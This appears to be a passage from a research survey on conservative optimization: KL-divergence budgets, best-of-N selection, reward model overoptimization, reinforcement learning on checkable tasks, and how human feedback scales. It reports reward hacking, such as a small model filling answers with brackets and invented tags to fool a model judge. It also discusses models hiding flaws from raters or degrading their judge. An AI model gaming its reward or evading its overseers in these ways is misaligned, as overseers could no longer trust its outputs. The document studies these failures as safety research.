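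Some of the features are undesirable, however. Patients who live longer are more likely to develop dementia and to pay more tax over their lifetimes. Patients whose operations succeed may complain more about pain, because those whose operations fail have more serious problems. An AI that preserved all of these features would deliberately cause some pain, avoid reducing the risk of dementia, and remind patients to file their tax returns.

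Armstrong therefore proposes that the AI ask people which features it may ignore, reduce or increase. It could describe hypothetical operations better than any in its data, such as a cheap, painless one that lets the patient leave hospital quickly. If people approve, it begins to optimize for those features. It stops when the usual connections between features start to break down. For instance, less pain normally goes with a better life, but it would not for patients drugged into constant cheerfulness. The AI starts with small changes and makes larger ones as it receives more feedback.

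Human feedback here is more specific than a general approval score, because people identify the directions in which the old examples are too restrictive. But the list of features is still a proxy. If every operation in the data respected the patient's wishes, respect for those wishes would have no correlation with the score, and the AI might not include it. Armstrong also warns that a capable AI might describe its favoured options in attractive ways, even if nobody intended this, because people would choose those options more often. The AI would have to treat people's answers as noisy and biased, and be more cautious than they ask it to be.

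### Shared assumptions

After the system has started work, all these proposals add information about what is safe. Marklund and colleagues assume a fixed objective in their main theorem and leave open the conditions under which continually updating the objective would avert catastrophe.

The proposals work only if errors at the edge are recoverable, or at least rare and small enough to survive. Iterated RLHF depends on this most, because people see the new behaviour only after optimization has produced it. If a policy overrates a new action and tries it, feedback can correct the mistake, unless the action disables the feedback or does permanent harm. SafeOpt and the asking-for-help algorithms are designed to prevent serious errors in advance, but they depend on smoothness or local generalization. If a small step can have an enormous effect, their guarantees no longer apply.

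Mentors and human comparisons also depend on people judging correctly at the edge of the validated region, where they have the least experience. A mentor must know a safe action in an unfamiliar situation, and a person comparing two outputs must recognize the better one. More comparisons reduce random errors but not errors that most people share. If nearly everyone prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, each round of RLHF lowers the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the mistake, and developers will believe they have validated a region when they haven't.

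Finally, the system must not distort the evidence. SafeOpt would certify a harmful stimulator setting as safe if that setting also numbed the nerves that carry pain signals. A language model could similarly learn to hide flaws in its answers from the people who compare them. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earns approval, including habits that happen to exploit a weakness in the overseers' judgement. If overseers rely on AI assistants that share that weakness, the extra checking would mostly repeat the original error.

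## How much performance is available near a trusted policy

Keeping a system near its base policy reduces its performance, and much of the dispute depends on how much. If the loss is small, developers can accept the limit while they work out how to check new situations. If most of the value of advanced AI lies far from any trusted policy, developers will keep finding reasons to loosen the limit.

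### Selection with a perfect proxy

In the simplest case, the proxy measures an output's true value exactly. Suppose that value is normally distributed across the base policy's outputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-N sampling then gives these results.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Average value of the chosen output | Chance of beating one ordinary output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
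| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 99.99% |

If values are normally distributed, the best of ten draws from the base policy averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 adds only about 0.6. More sophisticated methods face much the same limit. No policy within K nats of the base policy can average more than √(2K) standard deviations above the base policy's mean, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. The limit is 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats and 8.9 at 40 nats.

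A designer who stops at 100 draws instead of 10,000 gives up about a third of the gain, but the cap on how much selection can multiply the base policy's expected harm is 100 times lower. That looks like a good tradeoff for writing a summary, but maybe not for choosing a drug to put through an expensive trial.

The last column shows why mild selection can seem to give up almost no performance. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by win rate, which is how often people would prefer the chosen output to one from a comparison policy. The paper proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, provided that the proxy usually ranks pairs of ordinary outputs correctly. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, where selection exploits flaws in the proxy. But win rate doesn't measure how much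 better the chosen output is, so it can reach 99 percent when most of the possible improvement has not been achieved.

Many tasks either succeed or fail. If someone can recognize success, a policy that produces only the successes diverges from the base policy by 4.6 nats when the base policy succeeds one time in 100, and by 13.8 nats when it succeeds one time in a million. Choosing the best of 100 samples would succeed 63 percent of the time in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second. As with quantilizers, staying close to the base policy sacrifices little performance only on tasks that the base policy sometimes does well.

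### Where the true score peaks

With an imperfect proxy, more selection eventually stops helping. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured where this happens for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked both its score and the gold model's score.

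The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fit the results well:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero. The constant α describes how quickly it rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. The researchers derived the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

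The formulas also show how much performance is lost by leaving a safety margin. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats. Stopping at a quarter of that divergence, about 1.6 nats, still gives a score of 0.94, or 75 percent of the peak. At four times the peak's divergence, the gain is zero. For reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the peak's divergence keeps about 85 percent of the gain, although Gao and colleagues warn that their formula fails very close to zero. So when the proxy is a learned reward model, stopping early loses much less of the gain than overshooting can.

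The usual way to stop early is a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training. In these experiments, the penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In both studies, though, another AI model supplied the true score, so neither measures the gap between what a judge prefers and what people want.

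### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Developers train newer reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Each attempt earns a reward if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. This proxy is much harder to exploit than a reward model's score, so developers can optimize against it for much longer. For conservatism, it matters whether the resulting skills were already within reach of the base model.

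*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

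For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, so the average score with one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

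Yue and colleagues found other signs that training mostly sharpens what the base model can already do. The base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Its correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to 25 hard problems that it had rarely solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger teacher's solutions, extended the range of problems that a model could solve.

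The evidence on performance near a trusted policy mostly favors conservative optimization. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a policy that kept only its correct answers would have a KL divergence of just 5.5 nats from it. In one set of experiments, the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, was more than 40 points higher than the single-attempt scores of models trained with any of six algorithms. A great deal of unused performance was therefore close to the base model, at least for a system that can perfectly recognize correct answers.

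ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer on more varied tasks, is the main counterexample. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), its developers reported that it kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

### The follow-ups in 2026

Later work explains much of the disagreement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods reward an attempt for scoring above the average of its group. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the reward. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail more than 99 percent of the time. Ordinary training therefore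 teaches the model little from problems at the limit of the base model's abilities.

To address this, Cai and colleagues had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, trained the model on them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds. Across five models, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain required some help from outside the model, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result on distillation.

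Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can go further without a teacher. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that standard training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Falling pass@256 scores can hide this gain, because training too long on problems a model already solves makes its answers less varied. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for agents that look up knowledge. Training raised their best score at every number of attempts, and they began to solve problems they had previously failed.

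Newer evidence also suggests that training may not expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the developers cancelled a longer training run. Thirty problems are too few to settle whether this holds generally, and the developers had not tried a recipe like ProRL. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a middle position, that sharpening is safest when the base model already finds the right answer fairly often. On problems the base model rarely solves, training can eliminate the few correct solutions, so the proposed method keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those problems.

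Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so by that definition the base model could eventually solve any problem. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. In practice, the solution's rarity matters because making a rarer solution likely uses more of the KL budget. These experiments mostly used small open models, so they don't establish a ceiling for the largest systems.

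### Close in outcome, far in divergence

Even if a base model can solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, training may move the policy more than a few nats from the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from a mathematics competition, training had raised the average single-attempt score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then built a hybrid that took the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones, and otherwise sampled from the base model.

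The hybrid scored 18.4 percent, about nine-tenths of the gain, although only about 4 percent of its tokens came from the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" was enough alone to achieve about a third of the gain. The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

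The hybrid's KL divergence from the base model is much larger than "4 percent of tokens" suggests. At each borrowed position, the base model preferred another token, so it gave the borrowed token a probability of at most one-half. Choosing the borrowed token every time therefore adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, per position. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 were borrowed. Its total divergence was at least 170 nats per response, so a budget of 10 or 20 nats would have ruled it out.

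Much of that divergence is probably harmless, since a model that often stops to check its work will write very different text from one that doesn't. But it still counts against a divergence budget, so the usual way of training a skill can exceed a tight budget even when the base model already had the skill.

### Dropping the penalty

Some developers responded by removing the KL penalty. ByteDance and its academic partners did so in *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe for training reasoning models. They argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. This argument shows only that the penalty would hinder this learning. Separately, to avoid reward hacking, they replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. Although they don't present it as one, that change is a better argument for dropping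 the penalty, because a learned reward model is the kind of flawed proxy that the penalty guards against.

Their recipe reached 50 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for the standard method. But their breakdown attributes this gain to other changes and doesn't separately measure the effect of removing the penalty, so it doesn't show how much keeping the penalty would have reduced performance. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the training objective no longer refers to the base model, so the model can lose other abilities as it is trained to give correct answers.

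In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA and found that keeping a KL penalty made long training runs more stable and kept the model's answers varied. They suggest that removing the penalty makes more sense for a raw base model than for one that already reasons well, like theirs. Yue and colleagues' results suggest the opposite about variety. In their experiment, a small KL penalty left the one-attempt score about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

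NVIDIA's KL penalty was too weak to limit divergence tightly. Its weight was 0.0001, so as the formula is written, 100 nats of divergence would subtract only 0.01 from the training objective. A developer can keep a KL term for stability and still let the policy move very far from the reference policy.

The value of the penalty depends heavily on the reward, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a rule checked the answers, and in others, a language model with access to the correct answer graded each response. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

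| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, which was a nearly perfect proxy, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The penalty preserved performance with the model judge, which was easy to fool. Training without the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. In the same kind of experiment, the smaller model filled its answers with extra brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge.

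The last column shows gradient regularization, a different kind of restraint that steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply if the model's parameters changed slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such sharp peaks in reward often come from errors in the proxy. This method did best in all four cases, with no limit on distance from the base model. The performance lost under a KL penalty is therefore not a measure of what restraint in general would lose. But the test used small models, and the researchers warn that the method could also favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

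### Moving the reference

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA also kept changing the policy from which they measured divergence. When progress stalled or test scores dropped, they replaced this reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. They reasoned that a fixed reference eventually penalizes useful changes, until the penalty dominates training. In one case, a reset restored coding scores that had fallen sharply.

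Such resets allow the policy to go much further from where it began. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward R gives each output y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

If the developers make this policy the new reference and optimize again, the exponent becomes 2R(y)/β. After i rounds it is iR(y)/β, the same as after a single round with a penalty 1/i as strong. If rewards under the original policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, each round moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference, but after ten rounds the policy is 50 nats from the original.

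Best-of-N sampling is a more familiar example. A developer takes the best of ten outputs, trains the model to produce outputs like those, then takes the best of ten from the new model. The result is the best of 100 outputs from the original model. A third round makes it the best of 1,000, and the cap on expected harm rises from 10 times the original policy's expected harm to 1,000 times.

These resets change only what the developers call the starting point. The proxy stays the same, and people haven't compared it with the true objective in any new situations. In iterated RLHF, people also compare the new policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, where β is the constant from their formula. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the last, and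 the gain comes from the retraining.

Resets may still help in another way. Ackermann and colleagues tested them on a summarization task, again with a large reward model as the true objective. Resets beat a fixed penalty in three of four setups, raising one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62 to 78 percent. In the fourth setup, the win rate fell from 82.5 to 82.0 percent. Weakening the penalty did not work as well as resetting. On a second task, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for two.

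Their explanation is that each reset begins with a burst of rapid change, and if training continues after the reward levels off, the policy settles into a flatter region. In their measurements, the proxy also became more accurate on the policy's current outputs, so the next round started with a more reliable proxy. This suggests that some resets improve true performance, but the researchers could confirm it only by comparing with the gold reward model. A developer without one would have to rely on the flatness of the reward, which is another proxy.

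### Google DeepMind's judgement

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) considers limiting how hard an AI agent optimizes when it acts, including through satisficers and quantilizers. It concludes that this "would incur a significant performance cost" because the limits would restrict all of the agent's planning and execution. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the lost performance.

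This judgement is based on argument rather than measurement. The same document acknowledges that most methods for limiting optimization are untested in the most advanced systems, and calls for experiments on how much performance they sacrifice. Its short description of quantilizers also leaves out the base policy, which largely determines how much performance they lose. A random plan from the top 1 percent of a mediocre planner's ideas may be poor, while one from the top 1 percent of an expert's ideas could be excellent.

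In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base model solved 30 percent of the competition problems at least once in 16 attempts. If a checker could pick out the correct answers, best-of-16 would beat the 19.3 percent that the trained model solved in one attempt, while diverging from the base model by less than 2 nats. It would need about eight times as many tokens. If the trained model also had 16 attempts, it would be ahead again at 40 percent. By this rough test, staying near the base model takes much more computation and loses some performance, but far from all of it.

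Results obtained without a checker support Google DeepMind more. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model favour its own most probable solutions, without using the trained model. This raised its score on an easier set of problems from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent after reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. So how much performance is lost by staying near a trusted policy depends on whether the system can recognize a good result. For a long-term plan, where nobody can check the result in advance, the loss could be as large as the company expects.

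Google DeepMind objects to weakening the search for good actions but is more optimistic about other limits. It thinks that giving AI systems narrow tasks and limited resources would sacrifice fairly little, because problems such as curing diseases require expertise more than full autonomy. It also cites its own MONA experiments as a rare test of limited planning in language models.

### A stronger base policy

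The easiest way to get more performance from a fixed divergence budget is to start from a better base policy. In the normal example, if a new base policy is one standard deviation better on average, the best of 100 draws from it averages 3.5 on the old scale. Matching that with the old policy would take about 2,600 draws. The effect is larger for rare successes. If the base rate of success rises from one in a million to one in 100, the divergence needed to succeed every time falls from 13.8 nats to 4.6.

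Gao and colleagues found something similar when they compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but it still ended with a better result. Both policies peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison doesn't suggest that larger models have to move further from their base policy before they are useful.

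Mild optimization could look better every year as base models improve, because tasks that once required extreme selection become ordinary for a stronger model and need only a few nats. But the guarantees are only relative to the base policy. If the old base policy causes a disaster in one task per million and the new one does so in one per 10,000, best-of-100 sampling from the new policy could cause a disaster in as many as one task in 100. A model that finds rare brilliant solutions may also find rare harmful ones, and checking only the final answer won't distinguish them.

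A "base policy" can also be heavily optimized already. NVIDIA's starting model had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning. A policy could stay within a few nats of such a model and still produce text very unlike anything a person would write. Developers who replace the base policy also have to confirm the new one's disaster rate from scratch, which can take millions of tasks.

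## Whether checking can grow as fast as capability

A more capable system can search further for outputs that score well on the proxy, so people have to check the proxy over a wider range of outputs. Aouad and colleagues worked out how many comparisons a reward model needs before a larger divergence budget helps. If a developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, that number grows exponentially with the budget. Developers can do much better by choosing what to check as they go, and better still when a computer can check a result exactly, but exact checks exist for only some of the things people want from AI.

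### How many comparisons a budget needs

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large pool of possible responses, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable answer with probability p. Before seeing the prompt, the developer collects M comparisons, each of which records which of two responses someone preferred. The policy then sees the prompt and picks a suitable response, while staying within K nats of a base policy that ignores the responses' values. Its gain is the average true value of its pick minus μ, and this can never exceed

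σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain has one ceiling that depends on K and another that depends on M, and the lower ceiling applies.

The ceiling from K is the √(2K) limit on selection with a perfect proxy. For any positive number t, a standard inequality for KL divergence gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The ceiling set by M follows from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The developer has learned nothing about the others, so picking one of them yields μ on average. Of the compared responses, about 2pM suit any given prompt. Even a developer who knew their exact values could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of n normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Substituting 2pM for n gives the ceiling, except for the added 1, which accounts for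 the option of picking an uncompared response.

Both arguments hold however the developer trains the reward model, and even when people sometimes prefer the worse response. Within this theoretical model, a better training method therefore can't get past the ceilings.

p describes how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 1, every comparison is useful for every prompt. If p is 0.001, only one compared response in 1,000 is a candidate for a given prompt, so the developer needs 1,000 times as many comparisons for the same ceiling. Attainability has a similar effect in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, where the information a designer must provide grows in proportion to 1/attainability. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized quantity and don't estimate it for real prompts.

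If K is well below log(pM), the developer misses possible improvements. If K is well above it, the extra budget can't raise the ceiling and may let the policy exploit errors in the proxy. The developer should therefore set K to about log(pM), which means collecting about e^K/p comparisons.

| Divergence budget K | Comparisons if p = 1 | Comparisons if p = 0.001 | Limit on the gain from K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
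| 5 nats | 150 | 150,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 22 million | 4.5σ |
| 20 nats | 490 million | 490 billion | 6.3σ |
| 40 nats | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 8.9σ |

With p = 1, doubling the budget squares the number of comparisons but multiplies the limit on the gain by only about 1.4. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, also multiplies the predicted gain by about 1.4, since √(log 300,000 / log 600) ≈ 1.40.

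These numbers look a little less hopeless when restated for best-of-N sampling, which uses roughly log N nats, so the number of comparisons must grow roughly in proportion to N. A developer with ten times the computing power can examine ten times as many candidates, and would need about ten times as many comparisons to choose among them well. But buying ten times the computing power is much easier than finding ten times as many careful human judgements.

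### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers sorted these into 300 pairs per prompt, and the large reward model chose the better response in each pair. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, increasing the number of prompts from two (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 (300,000 comparisons).

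For 128 new prompts, the researchers used each proxy to pick the best of N responses, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. They then compared how well four formulas fit these scores, using R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. For the smallest proxy, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the two larger proxies, √log M reached about 0.99 and 0.97. The results were almost the same when the researchers reweighted the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the choices, R² fell to around 0.95 or 0.96.

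This is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns, since √M and M fitted badly in every setting. The evidence for √log M specifically is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the test could not distinguish √log M from log M, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy choices. If the gain were proportional to log M, 500 times as many comparisons would roughly double it. The experiment also fitted each formula's starting point and slope to the data, so it tested the shape of the curve but did not confirm the predicted factor of 1.4.

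Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on the 128 new prompts, because none of their responses had appeared in a comparison. The proxies still did well there because a reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones. The theory treats every response's value as independent and leaves generalization to p. The experiment's match with the theory suggests that real generalization has similar diminishing returns, but the proof doesn't explain why it should.

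Selecting from 8,192 responses also limits the divergence to about 9 nats, so the larger budgets in the table are untested. The researchers used another model's preferences instead of people's and did not train a policy. Most importantly for this dispute, they chose every pair in advance and left adaptive collection for future work.

### Choosing what to check

Suppose a developer wants to find the best of 1,000 responses, and people always choose the better one of a pair. Comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues do this in the construction that shows how close a developer can get to their ceiling. A knockout tournament takes 999, because each comparison eliminates one response. The developer still needs at least 500 comparisons to include every response once, so choosing each pair based on earlier results can't exceed the ceiling when the pool is fixed.

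Improving the pool of responses can reduce the number of human judgments much further. Three rounds of picking the best of ten responses and training on the winners give a result about as good as the best of 1,000 from the original model, but people judge only 30 responses per prompt. This works only if training carries the improvement over to new responses, which it can't do if the responses' values are independent.

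Wolf and colleagues tested something close to this by simulating iterated RLHF. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and used the score from a 7-billion-parameter reward model (the gold score) as the true objective. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

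Reward models that used only the latest round's preferences did much better than the first-round model, even though they had the same amount of data. So the improvement can't be due only to more data, and the source of the comparisons mattered too. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank each round, but more slowly after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimization after four. Part of the slowdown may be arithmetic, because adding 1,000 comparisons each round raises √log M by about 5 percent in the second round, 3 percent in the third and 2 percent in the fourth. A developer who wants steady progress may have to multiply the number of comparisons each round instead of adding the same number.

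Checking late can also do damage that later rounds don't repair. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the original policy avoided this. The safest procedure was therefore to keep improving the reward model but restart the policy each round, which limits how far the policy can eventually be optimized.

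### Getting more from each comparison

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows that a developer needs fewer comparisons between responses when those comparisons are better chosen. Its algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model then predicts which response a person would prefer in each possible pair, and the algorithm requests a comparison of the pair on which the predictions vary most.

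In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would teach the reward model almost nothing, because the answers mean the same thing. The algorithm instead selects "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison.

With a 9-billion-parameter language model, fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same win rate as 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's outputs. The researchers also project that a million comparisons would match a billion collected in the ordinary way, but this relies on extrapolating the ordinary method's curve to 5,000 times its largest dataset.

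In Aouad and colleagues' formula, even large savings increase the budget only slightly. A tenfold saving adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, and a thousandfold saving adds 6.9. But Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow with the amount of data. If it did, adaptive collection would change how the resources needed for checking grow, as well as their starting level. Asghari and colleagues' experiment measured how quickly an algorithm can learn a judge's preferences. It doesn't show whether the larger budget would be safe, because the same simulated judge supplied the choices and evaluated the final outputs, so a flaw in the judge would not have shown up.

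Developers may also need fewer comparisons if they start with a human-written reward and correct only its mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy on the written reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. The method learns a correction from these comparisons, adds it to the reward, retrains the policy, and repeats.

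The correction stays close to zero when the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the method lowers the reward for the worse behaviour and tries not to raise it for the better one. In the traffic simulator, for example, comparing blocked on-ramps with ordinary driving shows that blocking is bad, so the method can lower the reward for blocking without changing the rest of the speed reward. The method relaxes both rules over time.

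The researchers tested the method on traffic, insulin treatment, pandemic lockdowns and a simple grid where an agent waters tomatoes. The comparisons came from the simulators' true rewards. The repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and repairing a reward generally took far fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. The final policies also outperformed the reference policies. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy acted randomly.

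This method directs checking to the places that optimization reaches. The number of comparisons then depends on how many flaws the optimizer finds and how hard they are to correct, and most of the reachable set may never need checking. But stronger optimization can find more flaws. When the researchers trained a policy on the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, its true performance eventually got worse.

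Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and compare every pair of behaviours that the two policies can produce. It also assumes that they judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible choices, which is hard when the system is more capable than they are.

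### When the policy shapes its own judge

In all of these adaptive methods, the policy helps determine the data used to retrain its judge. This is useful when the policy's outputs expose the judge's mistakes, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses fails to fix the problem. By the time the reward model has been corrected for one mistake, the policy may be exploiting another.

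They treat iterated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. If the policy took that response into account, it would maximize

current reward + ⟨g, I⟩.

Here I is the change in the reward model's parameters when a response gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of change that would most increase the average reward of the policy's outputs. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when I and g point in similar directions. This second part, the steering term, is therefore positive if training the reward model on the response would raise the policy's future scores, and negative if it would lower them. Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves this term out and optimizes the policy as if the reward model will never change.

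The steering term can discourage cheating. Suppose a reward model gives a padded answer 5 points when it is really worth 2, and gives a plain answer the 4 points it deserves. Ordinary RLHF favours the padded answer. But once people judge that answer, retraining will lower its score, so a policy that looked ahead would see less point in producing it. In a simplified version, the correction to an answer's score is

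−(reward model's score − true value) × sensitivity,

where sensitivity measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. If the sensitivity is 1 and the correction has full weight, the padded answer drops to 2 points, and the plain answer wins with 4.

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding this correction during training, a method they call foresighted policy optimization. Since nobody knows an answer's true value, they estimate the error from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two versions. If retraining has just lowered the score of a kind of answer, they assume the score is still too high and subtract more.

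The method was tested on a language model with 1 billion parameters, with another model of the same size supplying the preferences. After 500 rounds, a third model compared the results on 817 questions. A version that used the preference model to calculate the correction beat ordinary RLHF in 63 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version, which relied on changes in the scores, was a fairly small improvement, winning 55 percent, with 374 ties.

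In a simulation with a neural network as the judge, the ordinary method drifted away from the best result when the network was too small to represent the true objective. A larger network mostly solved the problem, and so did keeping all the past data, even with the small network. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that developers should keep every earlier comparison. Avoiding the collapse therefore takes either a judge that can represent the true objective or a growing collection of data.

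The correction also depends on accurate feedback. If most people prefer confident wrong answers, retraining will raise the scores of those answers, and a method that follows the changes in score will favour them even more. A policy that looks ahead would then have an incentive to make its judge less accurate.

### Exact and learned checkers

A computer can check some outputs without comparisons. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, learned from millions of problems translated into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

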